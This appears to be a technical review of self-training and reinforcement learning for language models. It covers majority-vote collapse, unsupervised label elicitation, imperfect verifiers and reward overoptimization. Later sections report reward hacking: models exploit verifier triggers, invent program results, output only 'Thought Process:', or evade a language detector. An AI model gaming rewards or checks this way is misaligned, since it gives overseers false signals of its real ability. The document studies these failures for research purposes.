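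In a third experiment, He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the most common answer among 64 solutions was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They trained the model using the majority vote among eight solutions to each problem. One or two of these votes were right in a few early steps, and none were right after step 100. Accuracy on two sets of competition problems still rose.

The labels can hardly have taught the model any correct answers, so the gain must have come from something else. He and colleagues cite work that attributes early gains from intrinsic rewards to learning the required output format, which may explain part of the gain here. The model may also have begun to give its most common answer more often in general, which helps on any problem where that answer is right. In either case, a rise in test accuracy doesn't show that the votes were accurate.

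### Why more problems bring collapse

Training on those 32 problems did not cause a collapse, although nearly all the votes were wrong. The number of problems mattered more. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k for 600 updates of 32 problems each. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds and got the same result.

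With 32 problems, the model trains on each one 600 times and soon gives the same answer every time. All rewards are then equal, so the updates stop. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this is why training on the 30 questions of the AIME 2024 competition did not lead to collapse. The same effect also makes training on a small test set, as in *TTRL*, relatively safe. In a study by He and colleagues, training on 40 competition questions produced stable gains on those questions and on a second competition.

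This explains why small sets are stable, but not why a model trained on a large set should give every question the same answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on parameters that affect all questions at once. Such a parameter might represent a preference for a certain number or format.

In Ding's simplified model, each of N questions has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on question i are

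zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to that question alone, v is a bias shared by all questions, and λ is the strength of the bias's effect. With three solutions per vote, the average update pushes a question towards its preferred answer with force

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where p is the probability of the preferred answer. The force is zero at 50%, grows until p reaches 79% and then declines.

Suppose a model answers + with probability 62% on half the questions and − with probability 62% on the other half. The forces on the shared bias cancel. If a chance imbalance then shifts every question slightly towards +, the probability of + rises to 65% on the first half, and the probability of − falls to 59% on the second. The force towards + rises to 0.068 and the force towards − falls to 0.044, so the shared bias moves further towards +, which increases the imbalance again.

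If the questions had started at 95%, the same kind of nudge would move them to about 96% and 94%. The forces would be 0.035 towards + and 0.050 towards −, so the bias would shrink. This means that a shared bias shrinks when the model is already confident in its answers, instead of growing as it does when the model is undecided.

The outcome depends on whether the questions become confident before the bias takes over. A question's own parameter moves only when that question comes up, but the shared bias collects signal from all questions. With 16 times as many questions, each one needs 16 times as many updates to become confident, while the bias grows as fast as before. Ding derives the number of questions at which collapse sets in:

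critical N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[F*/F(a)]).

Here δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, F* is the largest possible force (about 0.096) and F(a) is the force at the starting confidence a. For questions that start at 62%, F(a) is 0.058 and the logarithm of the ratio is 0.514. The numerator is about 2.64 in Ding's simulations, so with λ = 0.1 the critical number is 2.64/(0.01 × 0.514), or about 514. The simulated runs at these settings gave 536. Halving the bias's effect on each question raises the critical number about fourfold.

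Ding also tested the idea on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. It trained briefly on correct answers, then on majority votes. Ding built a second version whose output reverses when the two halves of the input are swapped, which cancels any shared bias.

None of the 168 runs of this second version collapsed. After Ding added a strong shared bias to it, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. The ordinary network collapsed more often as the number of problems grew. For one starting model, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six collapsed with 512 or more. Accuracy in collapsed runs fell from 82% to 50%, the level of guessing.

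These results are strong evidence that a shared bias causes the collapse in this network. The theory is much less useful for predicting collapse. Using measurements of the network before it was trained on votes, Ding's best method was right 71% of the time about whether most runs would collapse, while always predicting collapse would have been right 73% of the time. For one network, the theory predicted almost no growth in the bias, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so it is unclear whether the same mechanism produced the threshold that He and colleagues found.

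That threshold is not universal. Shafayat and colleagues used 919 competition problems, well above the 512 at which the smaller model collapsed, and still matched training on true answers. Their model was specialised in mathematics and may have been more confident at the start, which raises the critical number in Ding's theory.

### Delaying the collapse

Ding's theory suggests training on questions where the model is already confident, and Shafayat and colleagues had already tried something close to this. They kept the one-third of DAPO problems on which the model's solutions agreed most, which they could identify without an answer key. The model kept improving over three passes through these problems and reached accuracy comparable to that of a model trained on the full set with true answers.

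They also trained the model on fixed labels, using the original model's majority answers. Training was more stable, and performance was similar. The model can no longer get a perfect reward by giving the same answer to every question, because the labels differ from question to question. Some labels are still wrong, and repeated training can teach the model those errors.

Fixed labels do not prevent accuracy from collapsing if the solutions are fixed too. He et al. made 1,024 updates using a single batch of solutions and the votes on them. The reward rose to its maximum, while accuracy on all three competition sets fell to zero. The model in Shafayat et al. wrote new solutions throughout training, which probably explains its better result.

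A more direct remedy is to reward variety across questions. In Ding's small transformer, a bonus for using + and − equally often kept the model from giving the same answer every time. Accuracy still fell to chance, because the model learned another rule that balanced its answers but was unrelated to the sums.

Stopping training in time also works, but it requires outside information. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on several test sets, so known answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, were enough to choose when to stop.

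### Labels that fit together

A model's judgements can also agree across different questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used this to label a whole dataset without human labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for the labels with the highest score

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

To measure mutual predictability, the method hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and adds up the model's log probabilities for the hidden labels. Simple rules determine what counts as a contradiction, for instance that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. The weight α sets the balance between mutual predictability and contradictions.

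A model might have to label four statements as true or false: honesty is more harmless than lying, lying is more harmless than honesty, writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse of that. The rules require only that exactly one statement in each pair be true, which leaves four possible labellings that logic alone can't choose between. A model trained on a lot of human text can predict the labels best when honesty and correct code are both labelled more harmless, because of its understanding of "harmless".

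The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally even if the score falls, so that it doesn't get stuck. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the finished labels and compared them with models trained on other labels:

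| Task | Accuracy with coherent labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Did a man or a woman write this blog post? | 79.7% | 80.5% (true labels) |

On the blog posts, people were right only about 60% of the time, so training on human labels would have limited the model's accuracy. The result for helpful replies is less striking than it looks, because the human training labels came from one person per example, while the test labels came from a vote among four people. The coherent labels were therefore better than one person's labels at predicting a group's vote.

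Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Another Anthropic reward model rated the resulting assistant as good, on average, as one trained with the company's human labels. The resulting assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

Success depends on what the model learned from human text. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats the pretrained model as a prior that favours some sets of labels over others, and classes the full training process as semi-supervised. The search uses no labels, but the prior comes from text that people wrote.

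The method fails when the desired concept is not one the model would think of. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun but asked only which of two poems was better, and the resulting labels were no better than guesses. The method can also give every example the same label, because that makes each label easy to predict. Without the rules against contradictions, this happened almost every time on the comparison of replies, but rarely on the questions about misconceptions.

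A more worrying failure is a coherent set of labels for the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on political statements that differed in both accuracy and leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning, even when the prompt was about accuracy. Extra punctuation in some solutions to school problems, or a character who agreed with them, also misled the methods.

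They also found that performance suffered when nearly all the training examples belonged to one class, as they would in a search for rare malicious code. When the data mixed mathematics with political opinions, the methods did not limit high confidence to questions with a definite answer. Combining several methods helped only partly.

Canavan and colleagues tested a variant of Wen and colleagues' method that takes less compute. The model labels examples repeatedly, each time using its previous labels as a guide. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had compared simple methods like this one with the original and found that its labels were about as accurate. So the original method probably shares these failures, though the tests don't prove it.

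### What agreement can tell about truth

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error of a majority vote into two parts. One comes from drawing only a few solutions, so that the winning answer may not be the one the model is most likely to give. The other is bias, which remains even with many solutions if the model's most likely answer is wrong.

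Sampling more solutions reduces only the first part. In the example with a wrong answer at 40% and the right one at 35%, the wrong answer wins the vote about 56% of the time with eight solutions and about 97% of the time with 1,000. The larger vote identifies the model's favoured answer more reliably, but here that answer is wrong.

Wang and colleagues note that the bias is generally impossible to detect without outside information. For example, the votes on two questions might both split 40 to 35 to 25, with the leading answer right on one question and the second answer right on the other. Any rule that uses only the votes must treat the two questions alike, so it gets at least one wrong.

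High agreement can still be a reason to trust a model's answers if they are right more often when they agree. Shafayat and colleagues started from this correlation, but measuring it requires questions with known answers, and it may not hold for a different kind of question. Training on agreement also weakens the correlation. Once the model answers every question unanimously, agreement can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

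Several proposals therefore add a source of disagreement. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* estimates rewards with an ensemble of models, which helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks solutions with tools, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. How much this helps depends on what the tool can check. A calculator would catch the error in the pencil solution containing 9 × 5 = 43, but it would pass a solution that misreads the question and correctly computes 9 × 5 + 12 = 57.

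## Evaluators that make mistakes

Every practical evaluator makes mistakes, and the final result of self-training depends on the kind of mistake. Random errors are the mildest kind. The evaluator accepts some wrong outputs and rejects some right ones, but the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the output is correct.

### How much random error a filter can tolerate

Feng and colleagues calculated this for a simple case. A model assigns one of two labels to each example, and a share p of its labels is wrong. A verifier keeps a share φ of the correct labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones, deciding on each example independently. A new classifier then trains on the examples the verifier kept.

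The verifier keeps (1 − p)φ correct labels and pψ wrong ones. The correct labels are in the majority as long as p stays below the breakdown point

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Suppose the verifier keeps every correct label and half of the wrong ones, so that φ = 1 and ψ = 0.5. The breakdown point is 1/1.5, or two thirds. If 60 of 100 labels are wrong, the filter leaves 40 correct and 30 wrong, and training succeeds. If 70 are wrong, it leaves 30 correct and 35 wrong, and training fails. Feng and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the new classifier matches the best possible one on every example if the share of wrong labels is below the breakdown point, and learns the exact opposite of the right labels if the share is above it.

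The breakdown point is one half without a filter, where ψ equals φ, and 1 with a perfect verifier, where ψ is 0. It depends only on the ratio of ψ to φ, so a verifier can reject most correct labels without harm if it rejects wrong ones at a higher rate. One that keeps 10% of the correct labels and 1% of the wrong ones has a breakdown point of 91%, well above that of the lenient verifier in the example. However, the model must then generate ten times as many correct labels as the new classifier will use.

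Feng and colleagues tested the formula on their eigenvalue task. Their verifier passed every answer within 1% of the truth and each wrong answer with a fixed probability. Even 10 million unfiltered examples, 50 times the original training set, produced a model worse than the one that generated them. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the old one at a breakdown point of about 0.65, where the verifier still let through slightly more than half of the wrong answers.

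In theory, the switch should come where the breakdown point equals the generator's error rate, and Feng and colleagues describe the match as close. But their generator was wrong in about 80% of cases, so the imperfect filter worked better than the theory predicts. This is probably because a network can get eigenvalues wrong in many different ways, so the wrong answers don't reinforce one another as they do when there are only two labels.

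The breakdown point also explained a surprising result in their experiment on news summaries. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, yet using Llama-3 to choose among Llama-2's summaries worked about as well as choosing at random. Using Llama-2's own probabilities worked better, and Llama-2 also had the higher breakdown point. So a model that writes better summaries isn't always better at evaluating them. But Feng and colleagues needed human summaries to calculate these breakdown points, so a developer without references couldn't have used them to choose an evaluator.

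### Random errors in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a simpler condition. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the outcome depends on the sign of

J = h − f,

where h is again the share of right outputs that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones. A right solution earns h on average and a wrong one earns f. Since training compares each solution with its group, right solutions gain probability if h is larger than f and lose it if h is smaller. If the two are equal, the model drifts without direction.

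Unlike the breakdown point, this condition doesn't include the share of wrong outputs, because a language model can improve in steps. In the example with 70 wrong labels, the filter left 30 correct and 35 wrong. A language model that reproduces these proportions is right 46% of the time, up from 30%, and a second round with the same error rates brings it to 63%. The classifier in the theorem can't improve this way because it gives the majority label every time. The language model does need to produce some correct solutions at the start, since training can only reinforce solutions it produces.

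Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. With J at 0.5, for instance, training should take roughly twice as long. They tested this on about 10,000 Python problems with a model of 3 billion parameters, randomly reversing some of the verdicts from the tests. The model initially solved 12.8% of new problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 training steps, the results were as follows:

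| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. The noisy runs were still behind when they stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy training reaches the same end point. The theory no longer predicts this if training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The reward and the penalty then balance at an intermediate accuracy, which is lower when J is smaller.

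False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. Rad and colleagues relate this to how fast errors vanish late in training, but their late-stage formula predicts an advantage for the verifier without false negatives, which did worse. The start of training explains the difference better. Their algorithm, GRPO, divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. When most programs are wrong and the verifier rejects all the wrong ones, nearly every reward is 0, the standard deviation is small, and the few accepted programs have a large effect. If the verifier instead accepts 70% of wrong programs, the rewards vary widely and the same J has less effect. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the formula makes the initial push towards right programs about 2.3 times as strong with false negatives as with false positives.

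Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that random errors did even less harm in a similar test. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of solutions to the same problem. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the final score by less than one point from 89.0%, and reversing 30% lowered it by 2.0 points. At 40% the score fell substantially. The validation set had only 90 problems, so the uncertainty is larger than these small losses. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

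How the errors were grouped also mattered. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of single solutions instead, a 10% error rate lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they reversed whole groups. This may be partly because of groups in which every solution is right. Reversing the whole group still gives every solution the same reward, so nothing changes. If only one result is reversed, that right answer gets a lower reward than the others, and training makes it less likely.

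These results don't hold for every model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems when its rewards were reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were reversed, even though J was 0.4.

Some Qwen models improve even when the reward contains no information. In one study covered by the survey, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may have seen the test problems before, or the training algorithm may have strengthened habits it already had. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so some of the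 apparent tolerance of random errors may be specific to Qwen.

### A verifier with a mistaken belief

A verifier's errors can also be systematic, unlike random errors, which have no preferred direction. This happens when the verifier consistently judges answers against a mistaken standard. Yi and colleagues analysed this case for linear regression. Their verifier has a belief about the true parameters and accepts a generated data point if it lies close enough to what that belief predicts.

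A version with a single number shows the effect. Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's belief is 1, and the model's first estimate is −0.8. The model generates numbers scattered around −0.8. The verifier rejects those too far from 1, which removes mostly low numbers, so the average of the accepted ones lies closer to 1. This average becomes the next estimate. Suppose the distance to the verifier's belief shrinks to 0.7 of its previous size in each round:

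| Round | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The estimate improves at first because the truth lies between its starting point and the verifier's belief. It then passes the truth and continues toward the verifier's belief. By the seventh round it is worse than at the start, and the error approaches 1. Anyone who measured only the first two rounds would conclude that self-training works.

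Filtering can also help when the model starts out unbiased, because it reduces chance error. Suppose the first estimate is the average of 100 real measurements with variance 1, so its expected squared error is 0.01 and it typically misses the truth by 0.1. If a round accepts unlimited generated data, it reduces the chance error to 0.7 of its size, which leaves a squared error of 0.0049. But it also moves the estimate 30% of the way towards the verifier's belief. If that belief is wrong by Δ, this adds 0.09Δ² to the squared error. The round is an improvement if

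0.0049 + 0.09Δ² < 0.01,

which holds for Δ below about 0.24. The verifier can therefore be more than twice as far from the truth as the model typically is and still improve it in one round. After many rounds, however, the model's error equals Δ, so a lasting improvement requires Δ below 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.24, the model first gets better and then ends up worse than it began.

Yi and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for regression with many parameters. The model converges to the truth if the verifier is unbiased, improves early and then levels off or gets worse if the verifier is slightly biased, and degrades if the verifier is strongly biased. Convergence requires the number of accepted examples to grow from round to round, so that sampling error vanishes. A stricter verifier makes the model converge to the same point faster. Even a perfect verifier needs several rounds, because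 each round removes only part of the original error.

Their proof uses inputs along a fixed set of perpendicular directions, which splits the problem into separate estimates of single numbers. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) draws the inputs at random instead. It also uses an exact verifier, which accepts every output within a set distance of the truth and rejects all others. Even then, a stricter verifier doesn't always give a better model.

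The model's outputs limit how much self-training can correct. If they contain little randomness, a strict verifier accepts mainly those for inputs the model already handled well, so training on them corrects little. Adding moderate randomness can reduce the final error, because some outputs are then close to the truth on inputs where the model's own prediction was wrong. When training updates only some of the parameters, making the verifier stricter first lowers the error, then raises it because too few examples pass.

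Yi and colleagues tested a filtered self-training loop on handwritten digits. The image generator started with 500 real images. A second network, trained to tell real images from generated ones, scored its output, and the loop kept the top 10% for each digit. They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. The best generator reached an FID of 21.17 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images.

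The strong verifier in this experiment was trained on 60,000 real images. Filtering passed some of what it had learned to the generator, so the improvement didn't come from the 500 starting images alone. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, progress stopped earlier or reversed. Even with the strong verifier, the generator's improvement plateaued, which Yi and colleagues attribute partly to the verifier's tendency to reject digits in styles that are harder to generate.

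They also retrained a small language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, keeping only the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written summaries of the same articles. The model's scores rose in the early rounds and then settled, whereas without this filter they fluctuated around the starting level. Both experiments agree with the theory that a model takes on its verifier's knowledge, but in both that knowledge came from human data.

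### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Some evaluators make systematic errors, which are mistakes that depend on a recognisable feature of the output, such as a particular word or format. A model in training can exploit these errors by learning to produce the feature that causes them, whereas it can't make random errors more likely.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds by planting errors in an exact verifier. Two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, learned to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each of 500 training steps used 64 new problems with four solutions each. Because Egashira and colleagues also scored every solution with the exact verifier, they could follow the true accuracy alongside the reward. After training, they tested the models on 500 new problems:

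| Planted error | Qwen: accuracy | OLMo: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
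| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Training with an evaluator that makes mistakes had three kinds of outcome. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly than with an exact verifier but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it stops rising well short of that level. In a collapse, it eventually falls. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delay, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after training with half of its right answers rejected. Systematic false positives caused the plateaus and collapses. The pattern was the same across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

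Models can learn to avoid a verifier's false negatives. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, so almost nothing earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector fail. Both models improved at arithmetic after a long delay.

False positives have the opposite effect. At the start, about one in five ordinary solutions was correct, but every solution containing the trigger word earned the reward. Training therefore made the trigger more common. Once nearly every solution contained it, all rewards were equal, so the model could learn nothing more from them.

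The abilities the model retained at that point depended on the behaviour that came with the trigger. With "Certainly", it put the word before mostly correct reasoning, so it kept the skill it had gained so far. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote what looked like a computer program and then invented a result, though no program had run. The reward reinforced this habit, which replaced the arithmetic, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

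The condition of Rad and colleagues doesn't cover the verifier with the "python" flaw, because it assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. This verifier accepts all wrong answers with the trigger and rejects all others. It also accepts every right answer, so J can't fall below zero, and under the condition, learning should continue as long as the verifier rejects any wrong answers. But an average over both kinds of wrong answer doesn't separate out those with the trigger, which training will make more common.

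### Why the initial error rate misleads

To predict which triggers do harm, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's conditional advantage. This is the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it, where an output's true advantage is

(true reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

In the pencil example, five of eight solutions were right, so the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. If a phrase occurs only in right solutions, its conditional advantage is 0.375/0.48, or about +0.77. If it occurs only in wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.625/0.48, or about −1.29.

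They trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any output containing a different three-part phrase. Four of these runs show how conditional advantage and initial frequency combine:

| Phrase that triggers acceptance | Frequency at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
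| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The first two phrases were about equally associated with wrong solutions, but only the more frequent one caused a collapse. The model learned to earn its reward by repeating the instruction to "reason step by step" and never gave an answer. The other phrase was so rare that correct solutions displaced it before the model could exploit it. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to appear in correct solutions, so they spread even when they were rare, and they led to plateaus.

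The verifier's overall error rate at the start didn't predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the truth on either side with one that accepted them only above the truth, or only below it. The one-sided verifier made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, yet it produced a worse model, especially with OLMo. A one-sided range teaches the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate, whereas a two-sided range keeps the truth in the middle. With either range, the verifier ended up accepting almost every wrong answer.

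The same flaw can also affect some models far more than others. A version of Qwen tuned to follow instructions never wrote the word "python" during training, so the flaw involving that word had no effect on it. But the verifier that accepted near misses, which had made the other models plateau, made this one collapse at all but the narrowest range. The model could already produce nearly right answers, and the reward did not favor exact ones.

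The flaw did less harm when the verifier rewarded it less reliably. When the verifier accepted outputs containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy began to fall, then recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the flaw and learned almost as well as with an exact verifier. Including "python" then earned half a point on average, less than doing the arithmetic earned once the model got most sums right. Occasionally scoring outputs with the exact verifier also reduced the harm, though it prevented plateaus more easily than collapse.

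These findings are compatible with the studies in which noise only slowed learning. Rad and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, and Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so neither gave their models a feature to exploit. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled errors don't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with models that predicted the test results, the best score fell from 90.0% to 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two judges differed in how many mistakes they made and what kind.

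### How real evaluators err

Egashira and colleagues chose their triggers in advance, so their results show what such flaws can do but not how common they are. The survey by Gupta and Joshi gives some idea of their frequency. Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly produce false negatives, for example by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected notation. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Judge models tend to produce false positives. On one set of mathematics problems, a judge model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Tests for computer code also tend to accept wrong programs, because a few tests can't cover every way a program can fail.

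Models find some of these weaknesses without help. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge model that approved answers just because they began like reasoning. After another model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With a different judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Similar failures occur with learned reward models, whose scores can keep rising while the outputs get worse.

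Other errors are systematic, but the model can't exploit them on other questions by writing in a particular style. For example, a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up, but only on that question. In a study covered by the survey, researchers replaced correct answers in the key with a model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Accuracy fell further as the number of errors grew, but it didn't suddenly collapse.

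In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined errors of this kind in tests that developers use. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 Python problems, with five runs of 400 steps for each of two sets of tests. The original set had about three tests per problem, and the other had about 105. The original tests accepted some wrong programs, and the same ones every time, so these errors could not average out as random ones do.

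The weaker tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points, but the resulting model was only 0.20 points less accurate on new problems. Given the margin of error, a loss of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set and found that about 48% were definitely wrong, so the extra reward wasn't merely a disagreement between two sets of tests. Two other small models produced broadly similar results.

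The model also showed no sign of learning to exploit the tests. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed about the same over 800 steps. Untrained models already made the same mistakes, so Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and did not teach new ones. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so a more capable model, or one trained for longer, might still find an exploit.

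The difference between these tests and the judge that approved "Thought Process:" is probably how widely a single trick works. Each weak set of tests accepts different wrong programs, and a mistake that passes on one problem usually fails on the next. A model would have to learn a separate error for every problem, which is hardly easier than learning to solve them. With the judge, the same opening words worked on every question, so each success made the model more likely to use them on all the others.

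## An evaluator that stays fixed while the model changes

An evaluator's error rate depends on the outputs it judges. Developers usually measure it on outputs from the starting model, but training changes what the model produces, so the error rate can rise even if the evaluator stays the same.

Suppose a judge model grades solutions to school problems. It accepts 80% of correct solutions and 10% of ordinary wrong ones, but it accepts every wrong solution that ends with "I have checked this twice." At the start, 60% of the solutions are correct, 38% are ordinary wrong ones and 2% are wrong ones that end with that sentence. In each round, the model that writes the solutions trains on the accepted ones and learns to produce the three kinds in exactly the same proportions.

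| Rounds of training | Right solutions | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct verdicts | Solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 14.5% | 82% | 54% |
| 1 | 89% | 41% | 78% | 76% |
| 2 | 94% | 86% | 76% | 80% |
| 10 | 76% | 100% | 61% | 85% |
| 20 | 26% | 100% | 21% | 95% |

Accuracy rises for two rounds and then falls, while the share of solutions accepted, which is the average reward, keeps rising. The share f of wrong solutions that the judge accepts is an average over the different kinds of wrong solution:

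f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …,

where w₁ is the first kind's share of all wrong solutions and f₁ is the judge's acceptance rate for that kind. Here f₁ is always 10% and f₂ always 100%. Training changes only the shares, and it moves them towards the kind that the judge accepts more often. After the second round it accepts wrong solutions (86%) more often than right ones (80%), so accuracy begins to fall, in line with Rad and colleagues' condition.

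Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the same process in trained reward models. Strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and the scores for these outputs depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

Collecting more human judgements of the starting model's outputs may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that if a reward model is too simple to match human judgement everywhere, the version that best fits the starting model's outputs is generally not the one that best fits later outputs, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose an answer's true quality is 4x − x², where x is its length in hundreds of words. Quality rises up to 200 words, then falls to zero at 400. A reward model that can only represent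 a straight line, fitted to answers spread evenly between 0 and 200 words, learns 2x + 0.67. It gives a 400-word answer a score of 8.7 instead of 0. A more flexible reward model could learn the curve up to 200 words, but the data still wouldn't determine its scores for longer answers.

### True reward against distance from the starting model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a model can change before a fixed reward model's scores become misleading. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two outputs the gold model scored higher. They then optimised a language model against each proxy.

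They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. They measured distance as d = √KL, where KL is the divergence of the optimised model, or of the selected answers, from the starting model. For best-of-n selection, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. The true reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

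The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The true reward at that peak is 1.25 above its starting level, and it falls back to the starting level at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for the same gain, so a given distance doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

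Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward declined more slowly. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect on the true reward as stopping earlier, though this result may depend on the training settings.

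Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the decline. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then outputs with higher scores still have higher true reward on average. When the noise varies as much as the true reward, each extra point of proxy score corresponds to an average gain of half a point in true reward. The true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy's score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. Best-of-n selection can find such outputs without changing the language model, because choosing from more answers turns up more unusual ones.

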